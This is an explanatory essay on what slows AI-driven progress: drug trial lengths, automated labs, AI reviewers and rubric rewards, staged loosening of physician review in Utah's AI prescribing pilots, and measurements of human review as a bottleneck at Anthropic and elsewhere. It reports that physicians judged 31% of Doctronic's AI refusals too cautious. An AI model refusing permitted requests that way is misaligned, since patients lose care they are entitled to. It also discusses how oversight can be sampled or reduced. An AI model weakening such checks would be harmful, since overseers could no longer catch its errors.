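By November he was telling investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* His 2024 essay had put similar results 7 to 12 years away, so the date has hardly changed. But the essay said that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing these diseases within ten years is impossible. MIT Technology Review objected more specifically that a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). At that pace, any cure due within a decade has to enter human trials within about three years.

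### Where the years go in drug development

Human trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, Phase 2 whether it seems to work, and Phase 3 whether it works in a larger group of patients. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, estimated how long each stage takes and how often drugs pass it. For AI-discovered drugs, the best-known count comes from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*

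| Stage | Typical years | Typical success | Success of AI-discovered drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 51% | – |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 | 69% | – |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% | 80–90% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% | about 40% |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% | too few to say |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 91% | too few to say |

The stages add up to 13.5 years, of which eight come after the first human dose. If AI reduced everything before that dose to an afternoon, the drug would still take eight years, and development would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

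One example is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. Insilico says it had a candidate after about 18 months and began Phase 1 in early 2022, less than 30 months after starting. The same work would take 5.5 years on Paul and colleagues' estimates.

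After that, the pace was ordinary. In a Phase 2 trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, but the company took from mid-2023 to late 2024 to run the trial and report the results. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group, though each group had only about 18 patients (Zuojun Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Medicine*). The company announced the start of Phase 3 in July 2026 (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*) and reported the first dose in September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Paul and colleagues estimate that Phase 3, regulatory review and launch take about four years. At that rate, the drug would take about eleven years in all, eight or nine of them after the first human dose, which is close to the eight in the table.

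AI has also shortened some of the work inside trials, mostly paperwork. *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes one example, and Anthropic's founders told investors that its models can cut the writing of a trial report from months to minutes. If this saved three months in each phase, it would take nine months off the eight years. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), the investor Bijan Salehizadeh says he fears that AI will be limited to such tasks and not help with larger ones, such as opening hundreds of trial sites, enrolling patients and monitoring the data. *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a more hopeful review by Marc Raynaud and colleagues, which proposes using AI to recruit participants and to decide sooner whether a treatment deserves more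 testing, though the tools still need validation.

AI could also save time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. At the typical success rates in the table, about one in nine drugs that enter Phase 1 reaches patients. If drugs succeeded at the AI rates in the first two phases and at typical rates afterwards, more than one in five would. For each approved drug, companies would then start about half as many drugs in Phase 1 and run about a third fewer trials overall, even if no trial became shorter. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, similarly aims to double the number of promising drugs the company can successfully test in late-stage studies.

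The evidence for this improvement is thin. The Phase 1 figure comes from 21 successes among 24 drugs and the Phase 2 figure from 4 among 10. With only ten drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A high Phase 1 rate also suggests only that AI designs molecules people can tolerate, while Phase 2 depends more on whether blocking the target treats the disease. In July 2026, Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* still reported more success in Phase 1, along with doubts about whether it would last. One AI-identified drug, for the nerve disease ALS, had failed to get beyond an early trial. Primack and Rychlewski cite a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited".

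### Automated laboratories

Before human trials, robots can run many of the experiments, and an AI model can choose the next ones. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to make a protein more cheaply. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which mixes the protein-making parts of cells in a tube instead of growing living cells. The model proposed mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to propose the next round.

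In six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The cost of the protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the $698 of the best earlier method. If each reaction took four hours, running them one after another would have taken more than 16 years. The robots ran thousands at once, but each round still had to wait for the one before it. People also had to load materials and improve the procedures. The experiment used a single protein that glows green, which makes success easy to measure, so it is weak evidence about proteins whose value depends on what they do in a patient.

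The A-Lab, a materials laboratory at Berkeley, makes inorganic powders. Its robots mix the ingredients, heat them in a furnace and examine the product with X-rays. Software then identifies the material from the X-ray pattern and, if it is not the intended one, chooses another recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reports that the laboratory made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

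In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined its X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. Many of the products appeared to be known compounds whose atoms were less ordered than the software assumed. The furnaces had worked quickly, but the automatic check was too weak, so chemists had to go through the results afterwards. Faster experiments can therefore increase the need for human verification and leave it as the limit.

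### Waits that more patients or robots can shorten

Adding centres to a clinical trial shortens enrolment but not the time each patient must be followed. The Phase 3 trial of rentosertib will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and follow each for 52 weeks, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026). If each centre enrolled one patient every two months, enrolment would take about 14 months, and the last patient would finish about 26 months after the first one started. With twice as many centres, enrolment would take about seven months and the whole trial about 19. Even with unlimited centres, the trial would take 12 months. Preparation, analysis and regulatory review add to that, but people could in principle speed them up.

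The 52 weeks are harder to remove. Lung capacity declines slowly, and one purpose of the trial is to find out whether the benefit seen after 12 weeks continues over a year of treatment, which takes a year to observe.

Amodei's answer is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics support him. To compare two equal groups of patients with the usual standards of evidence, a trial needs roughly

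*n* = 16 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

patients in each group. Here *δ* is the average difference the drug makes and *σ* is how much results vary between patients. If the difference is a quarter of the variation, each group needs 256 patients. If the drug works twice as well, 64 are enough, and if it works four times as well, 16.

He also cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators authorised after about nine months. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had about 43,000 participants, and its main result was based on 170 infections, 162 of them in the placebo group. Enrolling more people shortened the trial because those infections occurred sooner. This worked because the disease was spreading quickly and the vaccine was very effective. However well a drug works, detecting rare side effects still requires many patients. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case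 of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand.

Amodei thinks a year from start to finish is realistic for a very effective drug. That seems possible for an infection or a fast-growing cancer, where doctors can see within months whether treatment works. It is much less plausible for a drug that prevents Alzheimer's, because a trial has to follow healthy people until enough of them would otherwise have become ill.

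### Waits with a fixed length

The growth rate of living cells also limits how fast laboratory experiments can go. Many human cells divide about once a day in a dish, so growing a million from a single cell takes about 20 days. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes and reach a million in under seven hours. Researchers can save time by using bacteria, or by avoiding living cells as OpenAI and Ginkgo did, but only for questions where the results also apply to people. Running a thousand dishes side by side gives a thousand results, but still takes 20 days.

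When each experiment depends on the one before, these delays add up. Five rounds of a six-month animal study take two and a half years, however many animals each round uses. An agent that reasons better can learn more from each round and so need fewer of them, as Amodei also expects. With two rounds instead of five, the work would take a year. Simulators could replace some rounds if their predictions were reliable enough. Research on AI itself mostly avoids these delays because its experiments run on computers.

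Treatments for ageing take the longest to test. A laboratory mouse lives two or three years, so a full test of a drug to extend its life takes about that long, and the same test in people would take decades. Amodei predicts that AI-driven biology could double the human lifespan within five to ten years of powerful AI, but admits that people may not know by then whether it has. He hopes for biomarkers, measurements such as a blood test that would show within months how fast someone is ageing.

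A biomarker shortens the wait because researchers can measure it sooner than the outcome people care about, but it can mislead them. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, as on a placebo. Before relying on a biomarker of ageing, researchers would have to establish that it predicts how long treated people live, and the first time they do this, they would have to wait for those people to die.

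## The view that verification can be automated or reduced

Few of the tasks people give to agents involve waits that long. For a spreadsheet or a pull request, most of the delay comes from the person checking it. Some researchers expect that delay to shrink because they think AI will take over much of the checking, or will make so few mistakes that most checks become unnecessary. Others add that people have never checked everything.

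### AI systems that learn to review

AI systems can learn to check work, and a company with one good AI reviewer can run a thousand copies of it instead of finding and training a thousand more people. Suppose an agent uses an hour of computing to produce a piece of work and an AI reviewer uses fifteen minutes to check it. Review then takes up a fifth of the company's computing, however many pieces it produces.

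In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind assumed that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Where judging is still too hard for a person, they proposed training other AI systems to help. For example, if a user wants an AI to write a fantasy novel, assistants could summarise the plot, check the spelling and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the novel, so people can train the assistants first and then use them to evaluate the AI that writes the novel.

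Developers can also create an answer key for reviewing by planting errors, since whoever plants an error knows where it is. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert bugs into code and describe them, then used the results to train a model that writes critiques (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). But planted bugs may differ from the ones agents produce by accident, so a reviewer can do well in training and still miss real faults. Running more copies of a reviewer also doesn't supply information that the first one lacked. If a client mentioned a concession only on the phone, no copy can tell that the contract leaves it out.

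### Skill that carries over from checkable tasks

Verifier's law predicts that AI will improve fastest at tasks whose results can be checked automatically. That would matter less if skill at those tasks carried over to others. A model that practises mathematics may learn to break up a problem, notice a contradiction and start again, and the same habits would help with a legal brief. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that reasoning models can succeed without an easily verifiable reward. He cited as proof the company's Deep Research agent, which searches the web and writes long reports. But OpenAI also trained that agent on research tasks, so its success doesn't show how much of its skill carried over from mathematics and code.

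Maggie Huan and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Among more than 20 reasoning models, most of those that had improved at mathematics gained little in other subjects. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone. Its gains carried over to other subjects when it learned by reinforcement learning, but it often got worse at them when it learned by imitating worked solutions. Many of these subjects also had answers a program could score, so the result is weaker evidence that skill would carry over to legal briefs. Agents' scores have risen steeply on the Remote Labor Index, in which people judge agents' work on real freelance projects, but developers may have trained their agents on similar work, which could explain the rise.

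More reliable agents need less checking. In the earlier calculation, an agent that is right 95 times in 100 is worth using unchecked as long as an error does less than 19 times as much harm as a correct result does good. For an agent that is right 995 times in 1,000, that limit rises to 199 times. The user still has to do some checking to find out that the agent is this reliable.

### Rubrics in place of a single right answer

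Training on automatic verdicts works only where there is a ground truth to compare with, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out. For other work, developers can use a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI reviewer applies one at a time. With *k* criteria, the reward is

*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *c* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the weight of that criterion. Suppose someone with a headache after a fall asks for advice. A doctor might give a weight of 5 to advising emergency care if the person becomes confused, 3 to asking about blood thinners and 2 to avoiding jargon. An answer that does everything except ask about blood thinners scores 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats training on verifiable answers as a special case in which the only criterion is whether the answer is correct.

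*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that training that combined automatic verdicts on closed problems with rubrics on open ones worked better than training with either alone. Rubrics can help even in mathematics, by penalising faulty steps that happen to lead to the right answer.

Rubrics also save a great deal of expert time. In the earlier example, a lawyer needed more than fifty years to grade all 640,000 attempts at 10,000 training tasks. If the lawyer instead spends half an hour writing a rubric for each task, the work takes about two and a half years, and an AI reviewer applies the rubrics to every attempt. The lawyer's expertise is still important, so *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses experts to guide the criteria.

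A rubric can't penalise a mistake that its author didn't anticipate. If the answer about the headache also recommended a dangerous dose of painkillers, it would still score 0.7, because none of the three criteria mentions doses. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because a model that isn't rewarded for getting doses right isn't trained to improve on them. Rubrics extend training to many more kinds of work, but someone who relies on a particular answer still needs a reason to trust it beyond its score.

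### Sampling and undoing mistakes

People usually trust one another's work without checking all of it. A doctor passes exams, trains under supervision and then writes most prescriptions without another doctor's approval. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are many forms of control between approving every decision and having no control, including periodic audits and monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly. Security specialists make a similar case in TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), since companies will soon be running thousands of agents.

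Factories worked out how to reduce inspection long ago. In 1943, Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories proposed inspecting every item until a certain number in a row, *i*, were good, and then inspecting only a random fraction, *f*. As soon as an inspector finds a fault, full inspection resumes. If a share *p* of the items are faulty, the share that people inspect in the long run is

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

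Suppose inspectors check every item until 100 in a row are good, then check one in ten. They inspect 11% of the output if one item in 1,000 is faulty, 23% if one in 100 is, and 95% if one in 20 is. The amount of human work rises with the error rate, and nobody has to know that rate in advance.

Being able to undo a mistake also reduces the need to prevent it. Suppose a faulty software update would cost a company $100,000 if it reached every user for a day. If the company first releases it to 1% of users and withdraws it within an hour, the same fault costs about $42. This works only if the fault shows up quickly and the company can reverse its effects. Withdrawing an update doesn't make leaked messages private again, for example. Insurance can compensate victims of irreversible harm, within the limits described earlier.

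### How Utah loosens oversight in stages

Utah is applying these ideas to prescriptions. The state can suspend some of its rules to let companies test AI products. In October 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system prescribes creams for mild to moderate acne. Patients scan their faces with an app and answer questions about their health. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), so doctors don't have to check improvised ones.

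ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

| Patients | What physicians do | Reviews per patient |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 2 |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 1 |
| All later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | 0.1, plus those cases |

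Other accounts differ slightly. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser says the middle stage covers roughly the next 500 patients.

If each patient gets one prescription and the middle stage ends with the 500th patient, physicians do 200 reviews in the first stage and 400 in the second, an average of 1.2 per patient. By the 5,000th patient they have done 1,050 reviews, or 0.21 per patient, and by the 50,000th the average is 0.11. With only one physician in the first stage, the average at 5,000 patients would be 0.19, so the disagreement between the accounts has little effect on the average.

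Escalations matter much more. In an earlier Utah pilot, where the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, the system declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases. If Nolla's system escalated the same share of patients, physicians would review about 0.35 cases per patient in the last stage instead of 0.1. Escalated cases may also take longer than routine ones. Acne could well produce fewer escalations than the 191 drugs on Doctronic's list, but the saving depends on how often the system can finish a case without a doctor.

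In the second stage, patients no longer wait for a doctor, although a doctor still reviews every case. If the system makes a mistake, the patient may use the wrong cream for up to a week before anyone notices. That risk is modest for most acne creams, because a patient can stop using them, but it would be serious for a drug that can do permanent damage within days.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third can't begin before 28 December. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm that its system causes.

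Doctronic's experience suggests that loosening human review can be slow. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal after seven months. They had agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. When a physician asked for more information, a second one looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. Doctronic would fail Nolla's 95% test by the first measure but pass by the second. The second measure is more lenient, but the first counts some cases as disagreements even though the second doctor sided with the AI. Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews, and the state has started an independent review.

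### Rare errors and new tasks

A good record in the early stages is weak evidence against rare harm. Even if none of the first 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as about one in 170. Nolla's adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but that figure doesn't measure what happened to the patients afterwards.

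The 10% sample will also miss many rare errors. If the system makes a serious mistake once in 2,000 prescriptions, there would be about five such mistakes among 10,000 patients, and the chance that the sample contains none of them is 59%. Reviewing every side effect helps with mistakes that cause a rash, but much less if the app mistakes a skin cancer for a pimple, because the patient may notice nothing unusual for months. For errors like that, physicians would do better to review the riskiest cases, such as a spot that doesn't respond to treatment, than to rely on a random sample.

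Success at one task may not show that an AI system can do another. Nolla is considering prescriptions for birth control, but success with acne creams would be poor evidence that it can safely prescribe pills that can cause blood clots. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, compares such systems to doctors with a medical licence. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that Bressman and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors, whose training covers far more than one condition.

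One solution is to restart human review for each new task. In Doctronic's pilot, physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). This is safer but requires many patients. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, enough for at most nine groups to complete the first 250. The AI completed fewer than 600 of those requests.

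Changes to the system raise the same problem. Physicians judged 31% of Doctronic's refusals too cautious. Its co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. The extra approvals would come from cases the old version sent to a doctor, so the 91% agreement rate on the old version's approvals doesn't apply to them. Anyone who trusts an agent because of its record has to decide how much of that record still applies after an update.

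### When the law requires a person

Regulators may insist on human review even when an AI system has a good record. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The state refused the next day, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason will no longer apply once physicians review renewals less often.

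Utah also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may count as a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on the agency's restraint, which could end even if the systems perform well.

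The European Union's AI Act sets a more general duty. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting.

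Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, so sampling and monitoring may be enough for some systems. It is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people normally have to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, even if the system has a good record.

These duties don't apply yet. The first were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that EU safety law already covers from 2 August 2028.

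The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows them in some cases, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene. The amount of human work therefore depends on how many people ask rather than how many decisions are made. If a bank decided a million loan applications this way and 2% of applicants asked for a human, its staff would review 20,000 cases.

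## How much human review slows agents in practice

The most detailed measurements of how much human review slows agents come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has reorganised much of its own work around them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines the company's personnel records, logs of agent use, calendars and chat messages with interviews of 17 employees. It concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck for what the agents produce.

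### How Anthropic measured work and waiting

By August 2026, the agents that employees ran themselves were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for research teams. These ratios depend heavily on definitions, which are set out in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Employees' hours are the number of staff multiplied by 40 hours a week, so if people worked 50 hours, the ratio would fall from 6 to 4.8. Agent hours cover the time models spend generating text and using tools, and leave out waits longer than 30 minutes. If shorter waits count as work, the ratio is too high. The total also includes subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do parts of its task, so a session with ten subagents running at once can log ten hours of work in one hour.

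In interactive sessions, where an employee and an agent go back and forth, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for the person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports this as a share of elapsed session time, as do PyTorchKR and Dominguez. Fortune's short description of the article instead gives the figure as 80% of delays, which would be a much weaker finding because people could cause 80% of the delays even in sessions with hardly any delays.

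Agents can spend most of a session waiting and still work far more total hours than people. If an employee keeps three sessions open, each with ten subagents that work for 12 minutes of every hour, the agents do two hours of work per session each hour, or six hours in total.

### What the waiting costs

Elapsed time includes the hours when nobody is at work. If an agent works for three hours, asks a question at 6 pm and gets an answer at 9 the next morning, it has waited for 83% of the session, even if the answer took a minute to write. The 30-minute cut-off used for agent hours would exclude that night. Unless the 80% figure uses the same cut-off, some of the waiting it counts is time when people were asleep.

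Someone who is busy all day can produce the same figure by starting more agents than they can answer. Suppose each agent works for 12 minutes and then needs six minutes of a person's attention:

| Agents running | Replies per hour | Time each agent spends waiting | Time the person is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 10 | 33% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 80% | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 90% | 100% |

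Three agents take up all of the person's time, so any further agents only make the queue longer. Ten agents each spend 80% of their time waiting and together get no more done than three. If each reply took three minutes instead of six, the person could answer 20 an hour, and the ten agents would get twice as much done.

We therefore can't tell from the 80% how much output Anthropic loses. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent probably costs little, since the chips that run it can serve someone else in the meantime. The delay to the result is what matters. It could be very expensive if a website is down, but it does no harm if the agent is writing a report that nobody needs until Friday.

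Agents can also spend most of their time waiting when no person is involved. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes an overnight run in which agents built 11 features for a phone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. A manager agent approved the plans and merged the results, and two AI reviewers checked each feature. The model was working for 26% of the time. The rest went on test runs, builds, checks in a simulated phone, other commands and idle time. After a few changes to the set-up, the next run produced twice as many features. These results come from one developer's app.

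### Verifying, deciding and coordinating

Agents sometimes wait for a person to do something other than review their work, such as decide what to build next, repair a mistake or find out what a colleague wants. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Many of the replies that agents wait for are probably instructions, which even a perfect automatic verifier wouldn't supply.

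The share of these sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. This suggests that people were spending less of their time with agents on repairs, though it doesn't measure agents' mistakes, since some of the code was presumably broken before the agent worked on it. More experienced users also got more work out of each instruction. A typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. An expert therefore interrupts the agent less often but has more to check each time.

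Reading would take up a great deal of time if people read everything. A typical session in that study had four exchanges, and Claude wrote 2,400 words on average in each. That makes 9,600 words, or 38 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. Within Anthropic the volumes are much larger. Using the same reading speed, Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein lists some of the results:

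| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer reading for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of what these agents write, so most of it must go unread. The estimate probably overstates how much people need to read, because much of the output is progress notes, commands and abandoned drafts that nobody needs. But it probably understates how long it takes to verify the parts that matter. It assumes 250 words a minute, which is a speed for ordinary prose, and checking a contract or a piece of code takes longer than reading it.

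Agents also don't indicate which of their requests are important. An engineer at Anthropic compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger. To cope, employees have started writing instructions for agents, planning their work, setting agents to review one another and building dashboards to monitor them. Wilmers and colleagues call this meta-work. It rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes the 22% as a share of employees' time. But according to PyTorchKR, the figure comes from an automatic classifier that read 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, so it doesn't measure hours.

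Only part of this meta-work is verification, and some of it should make later verification take less work. A written instruction that prevents a common mistake removes the need for a correction each time an agent follows it. Dominguez reports that the number of standing instructions grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. Meetings also increased, by 20% for the median employee and 16% for technical staff who don't manage anyone. The company tripled in size over the same year, which would have increased meetings even without agents.

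Agents can also now work for longer between replies. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic (2025) found that Claude Code went from taking about 10 actions before it needed human input to about 20 in six months. That change alone would have halved the number of requests people had to answer, but they also started many more agents.

### Output grew despite the bottleneck

Engineers at Anthropic made 5.1 times as many code commits each as in December 2025. A commit is a saved change to a software project. Dominguez gives the increases for other jobs:

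| Output per employee | Compared with December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Engineers' commits | 5.1 times |
| Data scientists' database queries | 3.1 times |
| Legal staff's contracts | 3.1 times |
| Salespeople's deals | 1.7 times |
| Recruiters' hires | 1.4 times |

Output grew despite any limit set by human attention. An engineer who used to make ten commits in a 40-hour week had four hours for each, including writing and checking. At 51 commits a week, that falls to 47 minutes, so people must be giving each commit much less attention than before. Deals and hires, which need the agreement of a customer or a candidate, increased the least. This may be because an agent can't speed up someone else's decision, though agents may also do less of the work in those jobs.

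Anthropic's revenue rose sharply over the same period, so the growth might have had other causes. To separate them, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who had not. They measured how each person's output changed after the switch, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Output rose after people adopted agents. But engineers who choose to switch may differ from those who don't, and Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that "tool adoption is not random".

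More commits don't necessarily mean more useful software, as the researchers acknowledge. Dominguez trusts the commit count less than any other number in the study. An agent might split into five commits what a person would have saved as one. The researchers compared the quality of code that the same person had committed to the same part of a project in the same month, some written by hand and some by agents. The engineers deleted or reversed both kinds at the same rate. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but the comparison followed deletions for only 90 days. Code with a bug that nobody noticed in that time counts as good, and people will notice fewer bugs if they are looking less closely.

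Researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny, because Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if customers' slowness appears to be the only thing limiting them. It also published no raw data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The finding that agents produce far more than people could read is hard to dismiss, since it would hold despite large measurement errors. It is still unknown how much more Anthropic would produce if people replied faster.

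### Review queues at other companies

Three of the same researchers have since studied other firms for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), conducting 66 interviews about how AI is changing work at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported that layoffs were rare but hiring had fallen. Companies often got the most value from AI by changing people's roles and reorganising the workplace to suit it, much as factories did when they adopted electricity. This suggests that a company can reduce delays from human review by changing who does what. But these companies are all Anthropic's customers, and interviews can't show how many hours their agents wait for review.

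Software companies record when someone submits a pull request and when a reviewer approves it, so there is better data on code review. Osmani cites March 2026 data from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams. Faros AI followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams as they went from low to high use of AI. Median review time rose by 441.5%, to more than five times as long as before. Developers also merged more pull requests, so here too review slowed the work without stopping it.

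A review can take five times as long without requiring five times as much attention. Suppose a reviewer needs an hour on average for a pull request, and requests arrive at random. If *u* is the share of working time that the reviewer is busy, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from submission to approval:

*T* = 1 hour / (1 − *u*)

With four requests in an eight-hour day, the reviewer is busy half the time and *T* is two hours. With 7.2 requests a day, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and *T* is ten hours. The number of requests has less than doubled and each still takes an hour to review, but authors wait five times as long. At eight or more requests a day, the queue keeps getting longer.

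At that point a team must add reviewers, submit less or review less. In the Faros data, the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%, which suggests that some teams reviewed less. Osmani thinks this happened because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone decided on it. Some teams may also have chosen to merge small changes without review, as he recommends for low-risk code. Either way, waiting times alone understate the shortage of review, because unreviewed pull requests don't wait for a reviewer.

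In the same data, the ratio of incidents, such as outages, to pull requests rose by 242.7%, and the amount of code that developers soon rewrote or deleted rose by 861%. Faros has a commercial interest in these findings, as Osmani notes, and teams that adopted AI heavily may also have changed in other ways. If the figures are even roughly right, repair takes a lot of time that is not counted in measures of review.

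Osmani also uses figures from another analytics company, GitClear, to estimate the burden of review. People who use AI daily produce about four times as much code as people who don't, but only about 12% more than they themselves produced a year earlier. He attributes the gap to review work, but the two figures have different baselines. If the daily users were already producing more than three times as much code as their colleagues a year earlier, both figures could be true without any extra review. Bill Harding of GitClear says that stronger developers are more likely to use AI, which supports this explanation.

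### METR's trials of developers

A randomised trial can avoid that problem by deciding who uses AI for which tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, ran one with 16 experienced developers and published it in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

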